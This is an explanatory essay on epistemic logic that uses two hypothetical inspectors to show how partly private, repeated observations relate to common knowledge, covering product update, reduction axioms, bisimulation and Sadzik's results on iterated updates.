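# How Repeated, Partly Private Observations Can Become Common Knowledge

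## How does common knowledge of a violation differ from everyone knowing it?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In mutual knowledge, everyone knows the fact but may know nothing about what the others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. Each student may believe that she alone knows. If one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but every student now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows.

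The difference matters when several observers each see only part of the same thing and must act together on what they see. An observer who watches longer learns more about the thing itself, but she may learn very little about what the others have seen.

Two hypothetical inspectors, Ada and Ben, watch one industrial site through separate windows. The site's permit forbids running the pump while the river valve is open. The violation, *v*, is that the pump is running and the valve is open.

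### Possible worlds and knowledge

The standard treatment starts from possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way the relevant facts could be. Here, it specifies whether the site broke the rule and what Ada and Ben each saw. For each inspector, a relation links any two worlds in which that inspector would have the same information. A set of worlds with one such relation per agent is an epistemic model. In *Dynamic epistemic logic*, van Eijck and van Ditmarsch (2008) draw these models as graphs in which each world is a point and a line labeled with an agent's name joins two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Every world also has a line to itself for every agent, which the drawings usually leave out.

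Ada knows *v* if *v* is true at every world she cannot tell apart from the actual one. The actual world is one of these, so nobody can know something false. This sense of "know" credits Ada with everything that follows from her information, whether or not she has worked it out. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* offers two ways to read it: as the knowledge of an ideal reasoner, or as the implicit knowledge of an ordinary one. On either reading, when Ada or Ben fails to know something in the cases below, it is because of what the windows show, not because they think slowly.

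The other notions build on this one. The symbols come from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), which applied the theory to networks of computers.

| Notion | In words | In symbols | On the graph, starting from the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual knowledge | Ada knows *v* | K_A v | *v* is true there and at every world one Ada line away |
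| Mutual knowledge | Everyone knows *v* | E v = K_A v ∧ K_B v | *v* is true there and at every world one line away, whoever's line it is |
| Mutual knowledge of order n | "Everyone knows that", n times over, then *v* | E¹v = E v; Eⁿ⁺¹v = E(Eⁿv) | *v* is true at every world within n lines |
| Common knowledge | Mutual knowledge of every order | C v = E¹v ∧ E²v ∧ E³v ∧ … | *v* is true at every world that any chain of lines reaches |
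| Distributed knowledge | *v* follows from everyone's information taken together | D v | *v* is true there and at every world with both an Ada line and a Ben line to it |

Common knowledge implies mutual knowledge of every order, mutual knowledge implies that at least one person knows, and that implies distributed knowledge. The reverse implications do not generally hold. Halpern and Moses give an exception in which several processors base all their knowledge on one shared memory, so whatever the group knows in the distributed sense is already common knowledge. This exception does not apply to observers at separate windows.

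### Three cases at the windows

Suppose first that Ada's window shows only the valve and Ben's shows only the pump. The valve is open and the pump is running. Let *x* be the fact that the pump is running. Ada sees the open valve, so she knows "if *x* then *v*". Ben knows *x*. There are four worlds, and the actual one is at the top left.

```
pump on,  valve open (v) ---Ada--- pump off, valve open
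        |                                  |
       Ben                                Ben
        |                                  |
pump on,  valve shut     ---Ada--- pump off, valve shut
```

Ada cannot rule out that the pump is off, and Ben cannot rule out that the valve is shut, so neither of them knows *v*. But the only world that neither Ada nor Ben can rule out is the actual one, so *v* is distributed knowledge. Someone who knew everything that Ada and Ben each know would know of the violation, though no such person need exist. Halpern and Moses mention deadlock in a computer network as a practical example. The information that reveals it is spread across the machines, and a detection algorithm has to combine that information before any one machine can identify the deadlock.

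Both inspectors now have a view of the whole site, but Ben's window has a blind. Ben knows that Ada's window is clear. Ada cannot see whether Ben's blind is up or down. In the actual world, w1, the blind is up, the site is breaking the rule, and both inspectors see the violation.

```
   w1   ---Ada---   w2   ---Ben---   w3   ---Ada---   w4
   v                v                no v             no v
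   blind up         blind down       blind down       blind up
```

Ada cannot tell w1 from w2, but *v* is true at both, so she knows *v*. Ben has a clear view, so he also knows *v*, and he knows that Ada knows it. But Ada cannot rule out w2, where the blind is down and Ben cannot tell whether there is a violation, so she does not know that Ben knows *v*. Ada and Ben therefore have first-order but not second-order mutual knowledge of *v*.

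Both inspectors, Ada and Ben, have seen the violation, so each has ruled out w3, the world in which there is no violation. The violation is still not common knowledge, because for all Ada knows, Ben has not ruled out w3.

In the third case, there is no blind, and each inspector can see the other standing at the glass. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, uses this situation as his example of how common knowledge arises, with two people who are present when an event happens and see each other there. The model no longer includes the worlds with a lowered blind. Some uncertainty can remain, for example if Ben can tell whether the pump is discharging oil or solvent but Ada cannot.

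```
   v, oil   ---Ada---   v, solvent          no v
```

No line runs from either *v* world to the world without *v*, so the violation is common knowledge. Ada does not know what the pump is discharging, so that is not common knowledge.

### The chain-of-worlds test

In each case, the violation is common knowledge exactly when no chain of worlds leads from the actual world to a world without *v*, where each step joins two worlds that some agent cannot tell apart.

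Everyone knows *v* if *v* is true at every world within one step. Everyone knows that everyone knows *v* if "everyone knows *v*" is true at every world within one step, which means *v* is true at every world within two steps. Halpern and Moses repeat this argument to show that mutual knowledge of order n holds exactly when *v* is true at every world within n steps. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every order, so it requires *v* to be true at every world reachable in any finite number of steps.

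The test also shows the order at which mutual knowledge first fails, which is the number of steps in the shortest chain to a world without *v*. With the blind, that chain has two steps, from w1 through w2 to w3, which means Ada considers it possible that Ben considers it possible that there is no violation. In a model with finitely many worlds, one can therefore check the infinite list of "everyone knows that" conditions by following the lines outwards from the actual world until no new worlds turn up, and checking whether *v* is true at every world reached.

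Aumann states the test in terms of cells, the groups of worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. In the example with the blind, Ada's cells are {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, and Ben's are {w1}, {w2, w3} and {w4}. Merging overlapping cells until none overlap gives the meet of the two partitions. A fact is common knowledge if it is true throughout the merged block that contains the actual world. Here all four worlds form a single block, so *v* is not common knowledge at any of them.

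All the worlds in a merged block agree on whether *v* is common knowledge, and no agent's line leaves the block, so if *v* is common knowledge, each inspector knows that it is. Halpern and Moses conclude that a new fact can become common knowledge only if every member's information changes at the same moment. Ada therefore cannot come to share in the common knowledge on Monday and Ben on Tuesday.

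Aumann used the definition to prove that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to some event, then the two probabilities must be equal. It is not enough that each knows the other's probability. His counterexample has four equally likely worlds. To apply it to Ada and Ben, suppose the violation occurs at worlds 1 and 4, Ada's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Ben's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the actual world is 1. Ada gives the violation probability 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, but they can still disagree because Ben has to allow for world 3, where Ada would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

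### Why it matters when acting alone is costly

Suppose each inspector can issue a stop order, but the site obeys only if both issue one. An inspector who issues one alone achieves nothing and is penalized, perhaps by a lawsuit or the loss of access to the site. Ada and Ben therefore follow two rules: never issue an order without a violation, and never risk issuing one alone.

Under these rules, Ada and Ben do nothing in the example with the blind, although both have seen the violation. At w3 there is no violation, so Ben does not act. At w2 he has the same information as at w3, so he does not act there either. Ada would be alone if she acted at w2, so she does not act there. She cannot tell w1 from w2, so she does not act at w1 either. Ben can follow this reasoning, so he does not issue the order at w1, even though he sees the violation and knows that Ada sees it too.

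The example illustrates a general argument. Let *r* stand for "both inspectors issue the order", and take any world where *r* is true. What Ada does depends only on what she has seen, so she also issues the order at every world she cannot tell apart from this one. She never acts alone, so Ben issues it at those worlds too. The same reasoning applies to the worlds Ben cannot tell apart. Every chain that starts at an *r* world therefore stays within *r* worlds. So whenever the inspectors act, it is common knowledge that they are acting, and because they act only on real violations, *v* is common knowledge as well. Halpern and Moses prove the corresponding result for two generals who win if they attack together, while either is defeated if he attacks alone.

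Common knowledge of *v* is necessary here but not sufficient for the response. If Ada and Ben each expect the other to stay silent, each does better by staying silent. They also need an understanding that a violation in plain view of both calls for the order.

Some joint tasks need only a finite order of mutual knowledge, although no finite order is enough for the generals. In the muddy children puzzle, k children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that she is muddy. Halpern and Moses show that the muddy children can eventually do so if "at least one of us is muddy" is mutual knowledge of order k, but never can if it reaches only order k − 1.

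The inspectors' rule against any risk of acting alone is also stricter than many real situations require. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy 2025) discusses a game devised by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, in which two contestants see a toy sailboat and each have a button. If its mast is taller than a test boat's and both press, each wins $1,000. A contestant who presses alone pays $100. Suppose the same stakes apply in the example with the blind, and Ada gives probability p to Ben's blind being up and his acting. Acting is worth 1,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars to her on average, so she should issue the order if p exceeds 1/11. Ben, who knows that she has seen the violation, can then safely join her. First-order mutual knowledge is enough here, although Ada will sometimes act alone. If the stakes are reversed, so that joint action gains $100 and acting alone loses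 $1,000, p has to exceed 10/11. Common knowledge is therefore most needed where acting alone is ruinous, and common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "gives probability at least p", applies to the cases in between.

### Origins

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how people coordinate without an explicit agreement. Aumann gave the definition by cells in 1976. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, point out that the idea entered mainstream game theory through later authors who worked independently of Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest mathematical analysis was in a technical report that Morris Friedell wrote in 1967.

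Lewis's notion differs from the one in the table. According to *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen 2023), Lewis starts from a state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe obtains, such as Ada and Ben standing at clear windows in full view of each other. This state of affairs must give each of them reason to believe *v*, and reason to believe that the other also has reason to believe it obtains. If they share background information and standards of inference, and have reason to believe that they do, an endless series of higher-order reasons to believe follows. Nobody has to hold infinitely many thoughts, because a person can have reason to believe something without believing it. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because his definition doesn't guarantee that the belief is knowledge, or even true.

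In the sailboat game, both contestants know that the boat's mast is taller than the test mast, but by the chain-of-worlds test this is not common knowledge. The mast is 300 cm tall and the test mast 100 cm, and the contestants have a clear view of the boat and of each other's faces. Their eyesight has a margin of error, say 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one contestant, then for all he knows it looks 290 cm tall to the other, and for all the other would then know, it looks 280 cm tall to the first. After twenty steps, the chain reaches a mast that looks no taller than the test mast. Bozdag and Roy accept this result but argue that the contestants can still have common knowledge in Lewis's sense, because a person can have good reason to believe something without being able to rule out the alternative. Their argument assumes that the shared view of the stage provides the starting point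 Lewis requires. Ada and Ben would face the same problem if the permit limited something they had to judge by eye, such as the height of a waste heap. They don't face it with a pump that is plainly either on or off.

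## How is a partly private observation modelled?

An epistemic model shows what Ada and Ben know at one moment. When Ada looks through her window, the model has to change in a way that depends on how much Ben can tell about her observation. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, treat uncertainty about an event in the same way as uncertainty about the world, which is modelled as being unable to tell two worlds apart. Ben may be unable to tell two events apart, such as Ada seeing a violation and Ada seeing that there is none.

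An event model consists of a set of possible events and, for each agent, a relation linking the events that the agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, a sentence that must be true at a world for the event to be possible there. For example, "Ada sees a violation" has the precondition *v*. Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi point out in *Logics of Communication and Change* (2006) that events are informative because observers know their preconditions. An observer who knows an event's precondition can rule out every world where it is false. The examples in the 1999 paper are announcements, but the same models describe perception, whether or not anyone means to communicate.

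### Four ways of looking

Suppose there is a violation, neither inspector knows it yet, and Ada looks. The four event models below differ in what Ben can tell about her observation. In each, the actual event is on the left.

```
Public observation

   both see v
   (requires v)

Semi-private observation

   Ada sees v     ---Ben---   Ada sees no v
   (requires v)               (requires not v)

Private observation that Ben suspects

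   Ada sees v     ---Ben---   no look              ---Ben---   Ada sees no v
   (requires v)               (requires nothing)               (requires not v)

Fully private observation

   Ada sees v     ---Ben-->   no look
   (requires v)               (requires nothing)
```

In the public case, Ada and Ben look together in full view of each other, so there is only one event to consider. In the semi-private case, Ben watches Ada go to the window but cannot see what she sees. In van Benthem and colleagues' card version, Alice picks up her card and looks at it while Bob and Carol watch.

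In the third case, Ben is around the corner and knows that Ada may or may not have looked. He cannot tell any of the three events apart, although the drawing leaves out his line between the outer two. In the last case, Ben takes it for granted that Ada did not look. His arrow points one way because, when Ada sees the violation, the only event he considers possible is "no look".

As with worlds, every event has a line to itself for every agent, and the drawings leave these lines out. The only exception is "Ada sees v" in the fully private case, which has a line to itself for Ada but not for Ben.

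### Product update

Product update combines an epistemic model with an event model by four rules:

1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of event e is true at world w.
2. An agent cannot tell (w, e) from (w′, e′) exactly when she cannot tell w from w′ and cannot tell e from e′.
3. The facts at (w, e) are the facts at w.
4. If w is the actual world and e is the event that takes place, (w, e) is the new actual world.

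The second rule treats an agent's uncertainty about the world and her uncertainty about the event as independent, except that the first rule removes impossible pairs. The event model therefore needs to cover only what Ben can see of the look, not what he knew beforehand. In another of the card examples, Alice shows her card to Bob, while Carol sees only that Alice is showing a card. In the event model, it could be any of the three cards as far as Carol can see. Carol holds one of the three herself, but the epistemic model already includes that information, and the product takes account of it.

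For Ada's semi-private look, the starting model has two worlds, and neither inspector can tell them apart.

```
   world 1 (v)   ---Ada, Ben---   world 2 (no v)
```

Let *s* be the event that Ada sees a violation and *t* the event that she sees that there is none. There are four pairs to check.

| Pair | Precondition of the event | True at that world? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, s) | *v* | Yes | Kept; the actual world |
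| (1, t) | not *v* | No | Dropped |
| (2, s) | *v* | No | Dropped |
| (2, t) | not *v* | Yes | Kept |

Neither Ada nor Ben could tell world 1 from world 2. Ada can tell event *s* from event *t*, so she has no line between the remaining pairs. Ben cannot tell the events apart, so he has a line between them.

```
   (1, s)  v   ---Ben---   (2, t)  no v
```

At (1, s), Ada knows *v*, because this is the only world she considers possible. Ben does not know *v*, because he cannot rule out (2, t). But at both worlds Ada knows whether there is a violation and Ben does not, so it is common knowledge that she knows this and he does not. The violation itself is not even mutual knowledge, but it is distributed knowledge because Ada knows it.

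The look removed only Ada's line between the two possibilities about the site, and both possibilities remain. In the public case, a single pair remains, and *v* is common knowledge.

The private look that Ben suspects makes the model larger. Writing *n* for "no look", which can happen at either world, there are four pairs:

```
   (1, s) v  ---Ben---  (1, n) v  ---Ada, Ben---  (2, n) no v  ---Ben---  (2, t) no v
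```

Ben cannot tell any of the four apart. He no longer knows whether Ada knows, but it is common knowledge that he considers it possible that she has seen a violation.

It is easy to get such results wrong by guessing instead of computing them. In a version of the muddy children puzzle from Baltag and colleagues, three children all know that at least one of them is dirty. A and B are dirty and C is clean. A and B tell each other that they do not know whether they are dirty, and each can then work out that they are. C wakes up to what looks like the middle of this exchange. It is common knowledge that C suspects the exchange took place, but not that C suspects A of knowing he is dirty. For all C knows, she is dirty as well. If she were, A could not rule out that he himself was clean. And if he were clean, C would see that and would not suspect him of knowing he was dirty.

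Updates can also follow one another. Suppose that after Ada's semi-private look, Ben makes a private observation that Ada suspects but cannot confirm. The product has four worlds, joined in a chain by an Ada line, a Ben line and another Ada line. This is the model from the earlier example of the blind, where "blind up" means that Ben looked.

### False belief after a fully private look

The fully private look leaves three pairs.

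```
   (1, s) v   ---Ben-->   (1, n) v   ---Ada, Ben---   (2, n) no v
```

From the actual world, (1, s), Ben's arrows lead only to the other two worlds. In both of those worlds, Ada does not know whether there is a violation, so Ben wrongly believes that she does not know.

A model of knowledge requires each person's relation to link every world to itself. Ben's relation no longer links (1, s) to itself, so what is true at every world he considers possible may be false at the actual one. His relation now represents belief rather than knowledge. Baltag and colleagues note that this cannot happen if every relation in both models sorts the worlds or events into separate cells, because the relations in the product then do so too. The first three kinds of observation meet this condition, but the fully private one does not.

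A later event can make Ben's beliefs inconsistent. If Ada, after her secret look, truthfully announces that she knows whether there is a violation, only (1, s) remains, and Ben has no arrow from it to any remaining world. By the definition of belief, he then believes every sentence, including contradictions. In the 1999 paper, the same thing happens to a child who slept through a private exchange and then hears the others announce that they know whether they are dirty. A real person in Ben's position would probably conclude that Ada had looked after all, but product update has no step for revising a mistaken belief. If Ben had suspected the look, the announcement would have left (1, s) and (2, t) with a Ben line between them, the same result as a semi-private look.

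In another version of the scenario, the children who communicate are the mistaken ones. The third child only pretends to be asleep and thinks she hears the other two whispering, while they believe she heard nothing. Baltag and colleagues need four events to represent this, and the update turns a model with 7 worlds into one with 24.

### Common knowledge after an event

Product update gives the answer for any particular model. A logic of events should also provide general laws about what agents will know after an event, given what is true before it. Write [e]ψ for "if e can happen, ψ is true after it". The law for individual knowledge is:

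```
   [e] K_a ψ   ↔   ( pre(e)  →  K_a [f] ψ  for every event f that a cannot tell from e )
```

For the semi-private look, this means that Ben will know *v* after *s* if and only if, supposing *v* is true, he already knows both [s]v and [t]v. The first is trivial, because *s* happens only where there is a violation. The second means that if there is no violation then there is one, which is equivalent to *v*. So Ben knows of the violation afterwards only if he knew of it before. Ada can tell *s* from *t*, so only the first condition applies to her, and she is sure to know *v* after *s*.

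Logicians call such a law a reduction axiom because applying it repeatedly, along with similar laws for "not" and "and", removes every mention of events. Each sentence about the future then becomes an ordinary sentence about present knowledge, so a complete set of axioms for ordinary epistemic logic can be extended to one for the logic of events.

This method does not work for common knowledge. Whether ψ is common knowledge after a public announcement of φ depends on the chains of worlds that survive the announcement, which are the chains in the old model that run only through φ-worlds. The ordinary common-knowledge operator covers all chains, and the language has no way to pick out only those that stay within φ-worlds.

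Baltag and colleagues prove that no reformulation avoids this. For every number n, they construct two models that no sentence with up to n nested knowledge or common-knowledge operators can distinguish. One is a ring of 2n + 3 worlds joined by one-way arrows, and the other has an extra loop attached. In the plain ring, the route from the starting world to a target world passes through a world where *p* is false. In the other model, the extra loop adds a route where *p* is true throughout. Announcing *p* therefore cuts off the target in the first model only. Before the announcement, every world can be reached from every other in both models, so the common-knowledge operator cannot distinguish them.

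The logic still has a complete set of axioms and rules, and a procedure for deciding which sentences are valid, but it needs a special rule of inference. To prove that ψ will be common knowledge after an event, one has to find a sentence for that event and for every event that a chain of lines connects to it. Each sentence must guarantee that ψ holds after its own event. Together with the event's precondition, it must also guarantee that every agent knows the corresponding sentence for each event that agent considers possible. As in a proof by induction, one must first think of the right hypothesis. The rule does not supply a formula for what has to be true before the event.

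Van Benthem and colleagues regard the missing axiom as a flaw in the design of the language, and their remedy is to add the notion it lacks. Relativized common knowledge, C(φ, ψ), means that ψ is true at the end of every chain of one or more steps in which each step leads to a φ-world. Ordinary common knowledge is the special case in which φ is trivially true. The reduction axiom for a public announcement is then short:

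```
   [φ] C ψ   ↔   ( φ  →  C(φ, [φ]ψ) )
```

In the example with the blind, the chain that prevents common knowledge runs from w1 through w2 to w3, and the blind is down at w2. So at w1 the violation is common knowledge relative to "the blind is up", although it is not common knowledge outright. By the axiom, publicly announcing that Ben's blind is up would make the violation common knowledge, even though the announcement does not mention the violation.

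Relativized common knowledge handles only public announcements. After a semi-private or private event, a chain in the new model corresponds to a chain of worlds paired step by step with a chain of events, where each event's precondition is true at the matching world. *Logics of Communication and Change* describes such chains in a system called LCC, which uses propositional dynamic logic. Computer scientists developed this logic to reason about programs, and its formulas describe paths using sequence, choice, repetition and tests of whether a sentence is true. Common knowledge of ψ then means that every path made of any number of Ada or Ben steps ends at a world where ψ is true.

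Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi give the general axiom in *Common Knowledge in Update Logics*. They define a translation Tᵢⱼ(π) for each kind of path π and each pair of events eᵢ and eⱼ. It describes the paths in the old model that become π-paths beginning with eᵢ and ending with eⱼ in the new one.

```
   [eᵢ] [π] ψ   ↔   [Tᵢⱼ(π)] [eⱼ] ψ   for every event eⱼ
```

If an agent cannot tell two events apart, a single step by her translates to a test of the first event's precondition followed by that step. If she can tell them apart, there is no such path. For repeated steps, the definition allows the path to pass through one more event at a time, until it may pass through any of them.

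In the translated paths for Ada's semi-private look, Ben may step between any two worlds he could not tell apart before, while Ada may step only between worlds that agree on *v*. After the look, ψ is common knowledge if every such path ends at a world where ψ will be true once Ada has looked. When a message goes to some of the agents, the model has one event for the message and another for nothing being sent. Van Benthem and colleagues consider the axiom for this case too complicated to work out by hand, but the translation produces it mechanically.

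Every LCC sentence translates into propositional dynamic logic, which already had a complete set of axioms, so LCC has one too. LCC also covers events that change the facts, such as the site's operator noticing Ada at the window and shutting the valve. It does not include an operator for repeating an event an unspecified number of times. Van Benthem and colleagues cite Miller and Moss's result that adding one, even for public announcements alone, makes validity undecidable.

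### Secret messages and the size of the model

This framework assumes that the agents have common knowledge of a model, from which they work out each other's beliefs. In *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026) argue that this assumption fits badly with private communication in computer networks, where other machines should not be able to detect an exchange. They also object that product update applies to the whole model at once and so may leak information to agents outside the exchange.

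Their method starts from the desired result and builds an event model that produces it. Suppose it is common belief that neither inspector knows whether there is a violation, and someone wants Ben to believe that Ada believes *v*. Privately telling Ben "Ada believes *v*" would make his beliefs contradictory, because this sentence is false at every world he considers possible. The new method instead represents Ben's own beliefs and his beliefs about Ada's beliefs in separate parts of the model, and restricts only the second part to worlds where *v* is true. Ben then believes that Ada believes *v* but remains undecided about *v* himself, and Ada's beliefs do not change.

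Schlögl and colleagues prove that the method always achieves its goal and does not change beliefs that don't depend on that goal. It creates contradictory beliefs only when an agent had already ruled out what the goal requires. So far, goals can only be conjunctions of beliefs to be added, so they cannot require that Ben *not* believe something, or that one of two beliefs hold. Schlögl and colleagues leave public announcements and other group updates to future work. In their models, no agent considers the actual world possible, although an agent may consider possible a world with exactly the same facts. Even accurate information therefore counts as belief rather than knowledge, which makes the method more useful for studying deception and secrecy than common knowledge.

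Their point about model size applies more widely. They consider repeatedly sending a fully private message with the same structure as Ada's unsuspected look. Exactly one world in the model lacks *v*. If the model has N worlds, the event "Ada sees v" pairs with N − 1 of them and "no look" pairs with all N, so each update produces 2N − 1 worlds. The original two worlds become 3, then 5, then 9, and reach 1,025 after ten updates.

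Most of these worlds make no difference, because no chain of arrows leads to them from the actual world. Researchers usually compute the full product and then shrink it. Schlögl and colleagues instead define a "pointed update", which starts at the actual world and adds only the pairs it can reach by a chain of arrows. In their example, the model stays at three worlds however often the message is sent, and every sentence about the agents' beliefs has the same truth value at the actual world as it does there in the full product.

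A pointed update makes the model smaller only if Ben suspects nothing. If he suspects each look, his lines connect all the pairs, so the update cannot drop any of them. The model then grows from 2 worlds to 4, 8 and 16 with successive looks, and it shrinks only if one also merges worlds that agree on every fact and every belief.

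## Does repeating a private observation ever make it common knowledge?

In the example with the blind, both inspectors had seen the violation, but Ada did not know whether Ben had. If both keep watching and see the violation every day, their knowledge of each other's knowledge might build up until the violation is common knowledge. We can check this by applying product update once per day.

### Four events, repeated every day

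Suppose Ada and Ben now watch the river below the site. If the site has broken the rule, then on any day an oil slick may drift past Ada's window, Ben's window, both or neither. Only a violation produces a slick, so an inspector who sees one knows *v*, while an inspector who sees none learns nothing. Neither inspector can tell whether the other has seen a slick. Any violation happened before they began to watch, so *v* does not change from day to day.

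```
   both see a slick       ---Ada---   only Ada sees a slick
   (requires v)                       (requires v)
        |                                  |
       Ben                                Ben
        |                                  |
   only Ben sees a slick  ---Ada---   neither sees a slick
   (requires v)                       (requires nothing)
```

At the start, neither inspector knows whether there is a violation. Any of the four events can happen in the world with *v*, but only "neither sees a slick" can happen in the world without it, so there are five worlds after the first day.

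```
   v, both saw       ---Ada---   v, only Ada saw
        |                             |
       Ben                           Ben
        |                             |
   v, only Ben saw   ---Ada---   v, neither saw   ---Ada, Ben---   no v, neither saw
```

The drawing leaves out two lines to the world without *v*, Ben's from "only Ada saw" and Ada's from "only Ben saw". If both saw the slick, both know *v*. But Ada cannot rule out that only she saw it, and in that case Ben could not rule out that there is no violation. This chain has two steps, so the inspectors have first-order but not second-order mutual knowledge of *v*.

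Now suppose both see a slick every day for t days. A world now consists of a starting world and a list of t events. Ada cannot tell t days of "both see a slick" from t days of "only Ada sees a slick", because she sees a slick every day in both cases. Ben cannot tell t days of "only Ada sees a slick" from t days of "neither sees a slick", which could happen without a violation. So the two-step chain from the first day remains after t days, however large t is.

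Varying the events from day to day makes no difference. Whatever Ada has seen, she cannot rule out that Ben has never seen a slick, so she never knows that he knows. The inspectors can reach at most first-order mutual knowledge, for example when only Ada sees a slick on Monday and only Ben sees one on Tuesday. Because their rule forbids any risk of acting alone, they will never issue the stop order. If slicks pass the two windows independently, Ada may eventually become almost certain that Ben has seen one, but the definition of knowledge used here ignores probability.

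### When two models carry the same information

The number of worlds grows from 5 after one day to 17 after two and 1,048,577 after ten. Most of the new worlds differ only in when somebody saw a slick. To show that these differences do not matter, we need a test for whether two models describe the same state of information.

The standard test is bisimulation. Van Ditmarsch (2020), in *To Be Announced*, defines it as a way of matching the worlds of one model with those of another that meets three conditions:

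1. Matched worlds agree on all the facts.
2. If an agent has a line from a world in the first model to some other world, she also has a line from the matching world in the second model to a match for that other world.
3. The same holds with the two models exchanged.

Every sentence about who knows what, including sentences about common knowledge, then has the same truth value in matched worlds. The matching does not have to be one to one, so a large model can be bisimilar to a small one.

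The model after t days is bisimilar to the model after one day. Each t-day world matches the one-day world in which the inspectors who saw a slick are exactly those who saw one at least once during the t days.

| Matching world after one day | Worlds after two days | Worlds after t days |
|---|---|---|
| *v*, both saw | 9 | (2ᵗ − 1)² |
| *v*, only Ada saw | 3 | 2ᵗ − 1 |
| *v*, only Ben saw | 3 | 2ᵗ − 1 |
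| *v*, neither saw | 1 | 1 |
| no *v*, neither saw | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 4ᵗ + 1 |

The first condition holds because *v* is the only fact. For the other two, suppose Ada has seen a slick on some days. She knows *v*, but for all she knows, Ben saw a slick every day or never saw one. The same is true after a single sighting. If Ada has never seen a slick, she cannot rule out that Ben has, that there is a violation but neither of them has seen a slick, or that there is no violation. These possibilities are the same after one day as after ten. The same argument applies to Ben.

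One could also stop checking after the second day. Updating two bisimilar models with the same event model gives bisimilar results, and *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022) states that this also holds for sequences of updates. The second day changed nothing in the inspectors' information except the dates, so every later day with the same event will also change only the dates.

### Why repetition does not raise the order

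The chain argument from the river example also applies to other factual events, meaning events whose preconditions concern only facts about the world and not what anyone knows. Suppose that the same factual event happens in every round, and that after the first round some chain leads from the actual world to a world without *v*. If we replace every event along this chain with t repetitions of itself, we get a chain of the same length in the model after t rounds. Each event on it is still possible because the facts have not changed, and an agent who cannot tell two events apart after one occurrence cannot tell them apart after t repetitions either.

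Conversely, keeping only the first event of each list turns any chain in the later model into a chain of the same length in the first model. The shortest chain to a world without *v* therefore has the same length after every round. Repeating a factual event thus never raises the order of mutual knowledge of *v*, and *v* is common knowledge after the repetitions only if it already was after the first occurrence.

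This covers knowledge of plain facts. Other sentences are about knowledge itself, such as "Ada knows that the violation is not common knowledge". Sadzik (2006) proves in *Exploring the Iterated Update Universe* that when factual events are repeated, every sentence, including these, stays true or stays false from some round on, and he gives a bound on when this happens.

The sentence settles after at most r^(d+1) rounds, where r is the number of events and d is the sentence's depth, which is how many knowledge operators are nested inside one another. A common-knowledge operator adds one level, just as "Ada knows" does, although it stands for an infinite list of conditions.

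The reason is that there are only r different events. In a history of r^(d+1) + 1 rounds, some event must occur at least r^d + 1 times. Sadzik shows that deleting one of these occurrences does not change the truth of any sentence of depth d. Each knowledge operator leads from this history to others that some agent cannot tell from it. The rounds that used to contain the same event may now contain different ones, but with only r events available, at least r^(d−1) + 1 of those rounds still agree. Each further level divides the number by r again. After d levels at least two rounds still agree, so deleting one of them does not remove any event from the history entirely. Because the preconditions are factual, a history is possible wherever the preconditions of all its events are true, regardless of their order or number. A common-knowledge operator may lead along a very long chain of histories,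 but only the last one matters for the next level, so the operator divides the number by r only once.

For the four events at the river, the bound is 4² = 16 rounds for "*v* is common knowledge", which has depth 1, and 4³ = 64 for "Ada knows that *v* is not common knowledge", which has depth 2. These bounds allow the event to differ from round to round. In that case, the question that settles is whether some possible course of events would make the sentence true. If the same event happens every time, the first division is unnecessary and the bounds fall to 4 and 16. All these bounds are higher than necessary for the river example, where everything settles on the first day.

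The theorem also makes questions about the long run easy to answer for factual events. To find out whether a sentence will be true from some round on, it is enough to compute whether it is true after the number of rounds in the bound.

### The Finite Evolution Conjecture

Even if every sentence eventually settles, the model as a whole might not, because there are infinitely many sentences and deeper ones can take longer. In an early version of *One Is a Lonely Number* (van Benthem, 2006), van Benthem conjectured that repeatedly updating a finite epistemic model with the same finite event model produces only finitely many different models, counting bisimilar ones as the same. If this Finite Evolution Conjecture were true, every such process would eventually either stop changing or enter a cycle.

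The conjecture fits many cases. In one of van Benthem's examples, which resembles the repeated private message described earlier, the model gains worlds in the second round but remains bisimilar to the first-round model. He compares this with parlour games, where players' information becomes more complicated mid-game and simpler again towards the end.

Sadzik refuted the conjecture using a pebble game, which turns the question about infinitely many models into one about a single event model. Two players, Spoiler and Constructor, play on the event model with t blue pebbles and t − 1 red ones.

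- Spoiler picks a color and places all its stones on events. Constructor places the stones of the other color, using only events that Spoiler's stones already cover.
- In each turn, Spoiler picks a color and an agent, and moves every stone of that color along one of that agent's lines. A stone may stay where it is if the agent's relation links the event to itself.
- Constructor must then move the stones of the other color along lines of the same agent, so that they again end up only on events that Spoiler's stones cover. If Constructor cannot do this, Spoiler wins. If the game goes on forever, Constructor wins.

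Each stone stands for a round, and its position shows which event happened in that round. The blue stones represent a history of t rounds, and the red stones a history of t − 1. Moving the stones of one color along Ada's lines gives another history that Ada cannot distinguish from the current one. If Constructor can always reply, no sentence distinguishes t rounds from t − 1, and the model has stopped changing. Sadzik proves that repeated updates on a given board produce finitely many models, whatever the factual preconditions and the starting model, exactly when Constructor can win for some t above 1.

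Constructor wins on the river board with two red stones against three blue ones. The two colors need to agree only on whether there is a round in which Ada saw a slick, whether there is one in which she did not, and the same for Ben. Two red stones can always do this while staying within the events that Spoiler covers.

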